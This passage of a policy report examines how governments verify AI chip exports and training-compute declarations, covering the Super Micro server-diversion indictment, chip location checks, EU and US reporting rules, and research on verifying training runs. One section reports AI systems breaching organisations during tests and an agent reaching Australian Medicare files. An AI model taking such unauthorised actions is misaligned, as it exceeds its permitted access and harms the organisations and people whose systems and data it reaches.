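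The promise about trained models is even harder to check. The bureau wants to control the "weights", the numbers that make up a finished model. An inspector may notice that stolen uranium is missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place.

The bureau says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of these certifications, by any method it thinks appropriate. This wording allows it to visit a data centre or ask for records, but doesn't require it to do either. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are often formulaic, but nobody can investigate a foreign company's customers in 17 minutes, so the bureau seems to assume that exporters will mostly forward what buyers tell them.

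None of the certifications requires the applicant to say whether it has broken export rules before. The exporter must confirm that no party to the sale is on certain US blacklists, including the Entity List, where ZTE once appeared. A past violator not on any of these lists makes the same certifications as everyone else, although officials may consider its history when they decide the case.

The government also takes 25% of the revenue from these sales, according to Gizmodo. That gives it some reason to approve them and less reason to look hard for problems afterwards.

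### The Super Micro indictment

The January rule covers direct exports to China, but the largest known diversion case involves sales to Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, before the rule existed. Exporters needed a licence to send the servers to China, so each sale was legal only if the buyer was really the end user.

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

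*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives the prosecutors' account. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

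Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that "massive quantities" went over the whole period. The alleged diversion therefore totals between $510 million and about $2.5 billion, although news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted.

The end-user statements in this case were unusual because people at the seller allegedly helped to write them. According to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, which quotes the indictment, the defendants exchanged draft answers to questions about Company-1 on encrypted messaging apps and pressed members of Super Micro's compliance team to release shipments. Export controls that rely on the seller to vet the buyer assume that the two have different interests,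 but here executives at the seller allegedly shared the buyer's interest in having false statements believed.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Chang allegedly responded by managing the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

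The audits took place at warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working "dummy" replicas for audits, including one by Super Micro in August 2025. KEYT, citing the indictment, reports that on one occasion an auditor was off-site at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and that Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers instead.

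In December 2025 the Commerce Department made an end-use check, a visit by officials to confirm that goods are where the buyer said. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it. They unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

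### One guilty plea and one denial

Sun, who had at first pleaded not guilty, changed his plea to guilty on 8 October 2026. Some reports give the date as 9 October because a court filing made the plea public that day. He admitted four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March announcement had listed only the first three. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

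The plea makes it very likely that there was a scheme to divert servers. But a defendant who pleads guilty admits the offences, not necessarily everything the prosecutors allege, so the plea doesn't settle who else took part or confirm every detail in the indictment. No jury has yet tested the account of the staged inspections.

Liaw denies the charges. The judge first set the trial for 2 November 2026, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. By August, it had moved to 2027, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives the new date as March 2027 and reports that Liaw's lawyer had disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might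 matter to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

### A test that recognised labels

If the indictment is right, the auditors wanted to know whether Company-1 still had working servers with Nvidia chips inside, but they saw only boxes, metal cases and serial numbers, all of which could be faked with replicas. Such an inspection has s = 0 in the sampling formula, so a clean result should not have changed how suspicious the auditors were.

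A better test would have taken little effort. An inspector could have picked a server, connected it to power and run a calculation that only the real chips could finish in the time allowed. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, the first test would have exposed the fraud. Even if the smugglers had kept one working server in every ten, testing two servers chosen at random would have exposed them 99% of the time.

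The smugglers could respond by borrowing working servers for the day of the inspection. To catch that, the inspector needs to read each chip's serial number electronically and compare it with the manufacturer's shipping records. Changing a number stored in the chip should take much more skill than moving a sticker between machines.

These tests need some preparation. A large AI server may draw more power than an ordinary warehouse socket can provide, and a host can claim that unpacking a machine will void its warranty. But an inspector could agree on the procedure as part of the sale and still choose which servers to test on the day. If each test took half an hour, two officials working separately could test 22 servers in less than six hours, a small expense for goods worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

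Inspections also have to happen early enough. The shipments that prosecutors describe in most detail left in April and May 2025, about three months before Super Micro's August audit and about seven months before the Commerce check. Even an inspector who had recognized the replicas immediately could not have recovered the servers. A check soon after delivery can come too early, since the buyer can pass it honestly and ship the servers to China the next week. Officials therefore need repeated visits or a continuous record of where the servers are.

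The surveillance cameras happened to provide part of such a record, showing what Sun and the other broker did before the inspection. An inspector learns more from a month of loading bay footage than from an hour's walk through the warehouse, provided the host doesn't control the recordings.

It isn't clear how far the December inspection misled the officials. Prosecutors call the staging an attempt to pass the inspection. In a letter that Supermicro (2026) published in March, its chief executive, Charles Liang, went further, saying the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". He had an interest in saying so, because a company looks less careless if the government was deceived too. Within about three months of the inspection, prosecutors had the camera images and an indictment.

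The choice of auditor mattered as much as the test. The January rule bars laboratories with a financial interest in a sale from testing the chips, but the people who checked Company-1's warehouses worked for or on behalf of the seller, and one allegedly accepted the buyer's hospitality. An auditor who would rather not find problems can undermine a good test by testing the servers the host points to.

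### The buyer's growth and its data centres

Company-1's purchases might have given an inspector good reason to doubt it without a warehouse visit. According to CRN, Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer in the fourth quarter of the 2024 financial year, bringing in about $99.7 million of revenue. If Company-1 had spread its $2.5 billion of purchases evenly over 2024 and 2025, it would have spent about $310 million a quarter. The servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks of spring 2025 were worth five times what Company-1 spent in that fourth quarter. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the company supplied one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

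Fast growth alone proves little. Demand for AI servers was rising everywhere, and a new cloud company with wealthy backers might grow just as quickly, though it would need somewhere to house the servers.

A rough calculation shows how much space and power are involved. Suppose a server with eight chips costs $400,000 and draws 10 kilowatts. Then $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers, which need 62.5 megawatts when running, before cooling:

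power needed = (money spent ÷ price per server) × power per server

The $510 million alone would buy 1,275 servers, which would need about 13 megawatts. The real prices and power ratings would change these figures, but probably not enough to hide the servers in an office building. An electrical connection of that size involves a power company, which has its own contracts and meter readings.

Super Micro's staff seem to have asked about capacity, because the false leases would otherwise have been pointless. But a lease is another document from the buyer's side. The staff could have contacted the landlord or the power company directly, or asked Company-1 for electricity bills and confirmed them with the supplier. An honest buyer could normally arrange this in a few days.

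Company-1 could have replied that it was storing the servers until its data centre was ready. Companies do sometimes order scarce equipment early, but storing thousands of AI servers is expensive because they earn nothing in boxes and lose value as better chips come out. A compliance officer could accept the explanation for a few weeks, but would need a better one if the buyer kept ordering while its earlier purchases remained in a warehouse.

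After the indictment, Nvidia told CRN that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board", because the company gives no service or support to diverted systems, and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". If prosecutors are right, Chinese customers still took more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers in about three weeks, even though a server is less valuable without support and repairs can matter a great deal in a large data centre. According to Gizmodo, Nvidia had also called reports of this kind of scheme "far-fetched" in December 2025, the month in which Sun allegedly prepared replicas for the Commerce Department.

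Nvidia's policy on support could nevertheless help investigators. In a working fleet of several thousand servers, parts fail and operators ask for replacements and software updates. If a buyer with that many servers never contacts the manufacturer, the servers may be somewhere it can't admit to. Support records cost almost nothing to collect, because the manufacturer already has them.

Investigators can also look for restricted servers that have already reached China. ServerNews mentions earlier reports that four Chinese universities linked to the armed forces had somehow obtained restricted Super Micro servers. Such a find shows that servers are getting through, but investigators still have to work out which buyer they went through. Serial numbers would usually identify the buyer if anyone outside China could read them.

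The Super Micro case is unusual mainly for its size. Jacobs's *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* describes other operations in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere that involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. In early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, according to Constantin.

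### Super Micro's own record

ServerNews notes that Super Micro had already been caught making illegal shipments to Iran. The company's financial reporting had also attracted attention. Trading in its shares stopped in 2018 after it fell out of compliance with Nasdaq's listing rules, according to Fortune (2026). In 2024 its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned over concerns about internal controls.

The Iran case seems to have made little difference to how closely anyone watched the later sales. According to published accounts of the indictment, Super Micro's own staff started the audits after Company-1's orders grew. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor the summary of the indictment mentions any extra checks on Super Micro because of Iran. ZTE, by contrast, had a monitor and a suspended penalty after its first conviction, and the bureau knew which company to watch.

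A stricter regime for Super Micro might have helped, but only if it had covered the company's customers, because Company-1 made the false statement about end use. A seller's record of violations is weak evidence of whether a particular buyer is honest, but better evidence of how much to trust the seller's vetting. When a seller has such a record, it makes sense for someone else to verify its largest foreign customers. An outsider could have compared Company-1's purchases with its electricity supply without asking Liaw or Chang for anything.

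Super Micro's independent directors, helped by a law firm and a consultancy, finished an investigation in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, a senior vice president until March, because he had left. The directors did find that some employees had failed to apply export controls properly. Circuit Magazine reports that the company dismissed an undisclosed number of staff in sales, technical support and business development, but nobody in compliance.

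This is consistent with the indictment, which describes a compliance team that raised questions while other people worked around it. But the company has a stake in these findings about itself, and its directors chose what to publish. Supermicro (2026) says it is continuing to strengthen its export compliance programme. Outsiders will have more evidence if the trial takes place, because prosecutors will have to produce the messages and Liaw's lawyers can challenge them.

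The indictment did not charge Super Micro, but it caused the company's shares to fall 30% in a day, from $30.73 to about $21.60. Investors may therefore give large exporters a stronger reason to check their buyers than the government has so far, although the fall came only after someone else had found the problem.

### Chips that report their location

Jacobs reports that some members of Congress want advanced chips to carry location-tracking technology, and want Congress to have more power to review exports to rival countries. Tracking could give officials a record of where a chip goes after an inspector leaves, which neither a warehouse visit nor an end-user statement can provide.

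One way to do this uses the time that a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

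Suppose a server in Singapore gets a correct answer from a chip after 15 milliseconds. The chip can't be more than 1,500 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or anywhere farther north in China. A smuggler can't make the answer arrive sooner than the signal can travel, and a dummy server can't give a correct answer because it has no key.

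A slow reply is much less informative. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a chip in Singapore might take 40 milliseconds to reply, and a chip in China could reply in the same time. The method can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but it can't prove that a chip is inside. It works well in places far from China with a trusted server nearby. In northern Vietnam, where a data centre may be within 200 km of the Chinese border, even a two-millisecond reply couldn't rule out that the chip was in China.

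The method also depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracts the key from a chip, a small computer in Singapore can respond in its place while the chip itself runs in Shenzhen. This would probably be too difficult for the smugglers described above, but a government might manage it. A chip that is switched off, or that its owner keeps offline, can't respond.

Officials would therefore need a rule for servers that don't respond. A bureau that treated missing responses as harmless would have learned nothing from the warehouses full of replicas. If it had instead required every server to respond within, say, 30 days of delivery, the $510 million worth of servers from spring 2025 would have stood out by mid-June, two months before the August audit. Some honest buyers would also miss the deadline because their buildings weren't finished. They could ask for more time and let an inspector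 switch on a few machines, and the bureau could keep its other visits for buyers whose chips still had not responded.

Even a perfect location record leaves out much of what the January rule covers. A chip in Malaysia can respond promptly to location checks every day while a customer in China uses it over the internet. Officials would have to monitor what chips compute to learn more about remote use, which is harder than checking where the chips are.

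According to Jacobs, industry leaders doubt that such measures would fully stop the illicit trade. They are right, since not all older chips can gain the feature and a determined state could attack the key. But fully stopping the trade seems too high a standard for a measure that would replace stickers and leases as evidence. Foreign buyers also object that a chip that reports to the United States could be used for surveillance or give hackers a way in. A narrow design would reduce that risk, because the chip only has to sign a random number. It doesn't need to send the owner's data or accept shutdown commands, and independent engineers could check that it does neither.

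## What AI developers must declare about their training runs

Knowing where AI chips are doesn't tell officials what the chips are computing. To learn who is training the most powerful AI models, governments mostly ask the developers. In the EU, developers must report any sufficiently large training run, the computation that produces a model from data. California and New York use the size of training runs mainly to decide which developers must give them safety information. An outsider can check the size a developer reports against what the developer's chips could have computed, but no regulator has publicly reported doing so.

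### The notice to Brussels

The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which roughly means it could do serious harm across the EU. The company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name must notify the European Commission, even if it is based outside the EU.

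The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the compute threshold or it learns that the model will. Developers allocate chips to a large run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer with a lower estimate must keep counting, because later training may push the model over the threshold.

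The European Commission's guidelines require a developer's notice to estimate the model's training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and to describe how the developer arrived at the estimate. They don't require chip logs or electricity bills. A developer may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this and meet the extra obligations for systemic-risk models in the meantime.

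A developer whose total is 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission receives no notice from it. It also receives none from a developer that used 3 × 10^25 and failed to report it. The Commission can check whether the notices it receives are correct, but it has to search for developers that should have sent one and did not.

The duty has applied since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before then into compliance.

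### The Commission's powers and its first questions

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

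The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows examiners testing a model to be given as much access as the developer's own employees, including to source code and the model's weights. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the examiners do. This is a useful precaution, since Iraq apparently rewrote its biological declaration to fit the gaps that inspectors had published. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

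The Commission's powers are better suited to examining a finished model than to reconstructing how a developer trained it. Examiners with the weights can count a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but they would need the developer's training records to determine how much data it used. The Commission can also request those records.

Employees could help too, because the engineers on a large run know roughly how big it was. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers. If a developer hides a run completely, a tip from an employee may be the Commission's best chance of learning about it.

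The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other covered copyright and the summaries of training content that developers must publish. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. But according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about 10 companies got the safety questions and about 20 got the copyright questions. Her figures fit the Commission's statement, reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens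 of companies using new AI powers* (2026), that it had written to more than 30 companies.

It isn't entirely clear whether the companies had to reply. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), describes the requests as binding. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a chatbot. But the AI Act's separate article on models requires developers to supply what the Commission requests, so these requests were probably binding. A company that gives a false answer risks a fine whether or not the request is binding.

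None of these accounts mentions the Commission asking about training compute. It may have asked privately, but there is no public sign that it has tested any developer's figure.

### The American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models with more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU threshold. The compute total includes the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning and other modifications. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

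California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the law creates no agency to inspect training records. A developer that claims to have stayed below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also claiming that the law doesn't apply to it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, although developers had to start registering in November 2026. They will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum penalty therefore depends on a developer's record, but even $3 million is small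 for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. If an audit covers the compute figure, an auditor with access to the developer's computing logs could test it.

The US federal government once planned to collect more information than any of these states. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. The reports on clusters would have been especially useful, because officials could have compared the training a company declared with the machines it owned.

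### How a developer calculates the figure

A language model learns by processing text in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For many models, therefore,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

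Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but the training run would be far below the American thresholds.

The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, a calculation based on the full trillion would overstate the training compute twentyfold. Examiners therefore need to know the model's design as well as its size.

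The Commission also accepts a calculation based on the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15. Ten thousand such chips at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would complete the 1.2 × 10^25 operations in about 35 days.

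A developer can do one calculation from the token count and another from the chip logs, then check whether they agree. An inspector can do the same check after getting the token count from one department and the chip logs from another. A developer that wanted to lie would have to make the two sets of records consistent.

### Comparing the declared figure with the chips

Compute accounting means comparing the number of operations a set of chips could have performed with the number its owner declared. Suppose the developer in the example tells the Commission that training its model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. An outsider knows from purchase records that the developer has 10,000 chips, and from electricity use that they ran for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The declaration leaves about 2.2 × 10^25 operations unexplained,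 which is more than enough to train the 200-billion-parameter model.

A developer may have legitimate reasons for declaring training runs that used less computation than its chips could have done. It may have used the chips to answer customers' questions, train smaller models or run experiments. Its staff may have discarded the results of a failed run and started again. The developer may also have rented some of the chips to another company.

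The outsider's estimate may also be wrong. Utilisation is usually the least certain number, because only the developer can measure it directly. At 20% utilisation, the chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which shrinks the gap to less than 7 × 10^24. At about 12%, the 9 × 10^24 alone would account for all 90 days. That is poor for a large training run, but possible if the chips were often idle. The estimate could also be too low, because many chips run about twice as fast when they work with less precise numbers, and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

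The gap therefore justifies questions but does not prove that the developer lied. As with Iraq's missing anthrax, it is an upper limit on what the developer might be hiding. But unlike Iraq's story about hospitals, the developer's explanations must account for the whole gap.

Suppose the developer says it spent the other operations serving customers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10^11 for this model. To use 2.2 × 10^25 operations, the model would have had to process about 55 trillion tokens, or some 600 billion a day. Serving customers usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so fewer tokens could have kept the chips just as busy. Even so, that much business should generate bills and network traffic. Failed runs should also leave error logs and saved copies of the unfinished model.

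A developer whose compute totals match could still have trained an undeclared model on rented chips abroad, or on chips that outsiders don't know it has. Compute accounting only covers known chips, and diversion of the kind alleged in the Super Micro case makes the list of known chips less complete. Matching totals also don't establish which model the chips were training, which requires technical proof from the run itself.

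### What counts as training

Even an honest developer can struggle to say where training begins and ends. The European Commission's guidelines settle some of the common cases:

| Work by the developer or others | Does it count towards the model's 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) by the same developer | Yes, added to the original run |
| Fine-tuning by another company | No, but that company takes on duties of its own if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
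| Generating synthetic data (training material that a model writes) | Yes, including discarded material, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training a larger model to teach this one, known as distillation | No |
| Training several models and later combining their weights | Yes, for all the models combined |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

These rules are sensible individually, but they can produce odd results. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100, but if it publishes the data, it may not have to count any of them. Two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP are each well below the threshold, but if the developer combines the two models, the result is above it. Someone who checked the runs separately would see no reason for a notice.

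Distillation leaves a larger gap in compute declarations. A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for research and use it to teach a smaller model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The smaller model may inherit much of the larger one's ability, but its compute total excludes the larger one's training. The Commission can still classify the smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it would have to test the model to discover them, since the declared compute would not reveal them.

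The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers can take more computation than adjusting the parameters. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run, 3 × 10^24 to generate answers and 1 × 10^24 to adjust the parameters. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer counts answer generation, but only 9 × 10^24 if it doesn't, in which case it sends no notice.

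The guidelines' annex on compute doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. The higher total is probably right, because developers must generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the answers resemble synthetic data. But the annex excludes the training of separate models that score the answers, so a developer could honestly misjudge what the exclusion covers.

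Developers may also report an estimate if they believe it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. This margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training starts, but near the threshold it can determine whether a company reports at all. Developers must document their assumptions and uncertainties, so if every doubtful choice lowered the total, an examiner can at least ask why.

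The Commission may also change the threshold. Reviewing it is one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A new threshold would change who has to report, but companies close to it would have the same doubts about what to count.

### Developers' records of disclosure

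No authority has publicly found that an AI developer falsified a training compute figure, so regulators in this area are not yet dealing with past violators, as they were with Iraq or ZTE. Some developers have a record of disclosing other information late or not at all.

According to Mondaq, the companies that received the Commission's copyright questions had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission hasn't named them. Some may not have been late, because the extension to August 2027 for older models covers these summaries too.

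The better-known cases concern incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about unauthorised cyber activity by their AI systems, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Both companies have acknowledged that their software attacked other companies during tests. Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. It is fairer to measure the delay from when a company discovers a breach than from when the breach occurs, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't discovered.

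OpenAI also delayed telling Australia that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had gained access to files from the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. How serious the delay was depends on when OpenAI's staff understood what the agent had reached, and on what Australian law required of them then.

Late disclosure is very different from sanctions evasion. ZTE falsified its records, whereas a company that reports an incident late has still reported it. The delay may come from an unfinished investigation, cautious lawyers or a wish to avoid embarrassment. Such a delay is weak evidence that the company would falsify a compute figure, but better evidence of how long a regulator may wait for bad news. If a notice about a training run is months late, the Commission may not receive it until the model is on sale.

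## Checking a training-run declaration without trusting its author

No regulator has publicly tested a developer's training compute figure, but researchers have been designing ways to do it since 2023. Their designs are mostly meant for rival governments, which would trust each other much less than the European Commission trusts a developer. Parts of these designs have worked on small models, but none has yet run as a complete system in a large data centre. A developer with hidden chips could evade most of them.

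A developer might declare "we trained this model on this data with this much compute", or "we used these chips only to answer customers' questions". To check either claim, an inspector has to find the developer's chips and establish what they computed. For the first, the inspector also has to show that the model came from the declared training run.

### Shavit's proposal

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a system that would do all of this (Chinchilla is a language model). It assumes a cheater who wants to appear compliant, so a single clear discovery is enough for the inspector. It works as follows:

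1. Governments keep a register of who owns each advanced chip, starting at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such chips.
2. Software built into each chip copies the model's weights from the chip's memory at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average. The chip keeps a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single number. The owner stores the copy itself.
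3. During each training run, the developer saves a transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For every hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the training run that led to those weights.
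6. Inspectors re-run randomly chosen segments of the transcript. They start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data and see whether they arrive at the next.

The fifth step tests whether the declaration is complete, which few checks on declarations can do. If a developer leaves out a training run, the chips used for it will hold hashes that match no declared transcript. Each chip stores only a slice of a large model, but even a slice contains millions of numbers, so a false transcript is very unlikely to produce the same numbers by accident.

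Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. For an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to examine about 771 chips a year to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but only 60 to enforce a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Either sample would give them a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days, a run at least twice the size of the limit.

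Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors could police training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. His estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who could each examine 1,000 chips a year. The work grows in proportion to the number of chips and their speed, so the estimate needs updating as both increase.

The inspectors must decide how much of each transcript to re-run. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and 5% of them are false. If re-running always exposes a false segment, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If re-running exposes a false segment only half the time, the chance falls to about 78%.

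Re-running 59 of the 10,000 segments repeats about 0.6% of the original computation. For the earlier example of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run on 10,000 H100s, 100 similar chips could do the checks in about three weeks. But the developer would have to store 10,000 checkpoints, and each may take up terabytes. Using 1,000 segments would cut the storage to a tenth, but 59 checks would repeat about 6% of the run. Shavit thought developers would accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than 20%.

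### Testing a declared history

To lie about its training data, a developer needs a false training transcript that ends in the real model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces two defences against such transcripts.

One check requires the developer to compute a hash of the whole dataset and use it to set both the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character of the dataset produces a completely different order, so a developer can't finish training and then search for a more innocent-looking dataset that would fit the same checkpoints.

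The other test works because a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. An inspector can take 1% of the text declared for a segment of the training run and measure how well different checkpoints predict it. If the declaration is true, the advantage should peak at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Together, the two tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

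Choi and colleagues tried the tests mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. This took roughly 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly two million times less compute than the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run. The tests exposed transcripts stitched together from two different runs. They also distinguished honest segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

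Undeclared data was harder to detect. The memory test missed it because an inspector can't test a model on text that the developer has never disclosed. Re-running the segment exposed it, even when the undeclared material amounted to only 5%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that smaller additions could still go undetected, and they don't prove that a determined cheater couldn't evade the tests. The memory effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

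The defence based on data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during training. A developer that does a third of its training this way could use the defence only for the other two thirds.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model and can't watch the work. The company records hashes as it trains, and the customer has some of the blocks re-run to see whether the results match. Customers can check many blocks at once, and the company doesn't need special hardware. But the system protects against a company that cuts corners to save money, and a government hiding a military model would probably try much harder to avoid detection.

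### Checking what the chips were used for

If a developer declares that its chips only answered customers' questions, the inspector has no training transcript to examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that taps every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It sends the inspector only hashes of the traffic, while the owner keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the questions and answers behind them. Re-running the declared model on those questions then shows whether it would have given those answers.

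About 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of exposing an owner that misreported 0.1% of its records. This holds even with billions of records, so checking a huge data centre need not take much more work than checking a medium-sized one.

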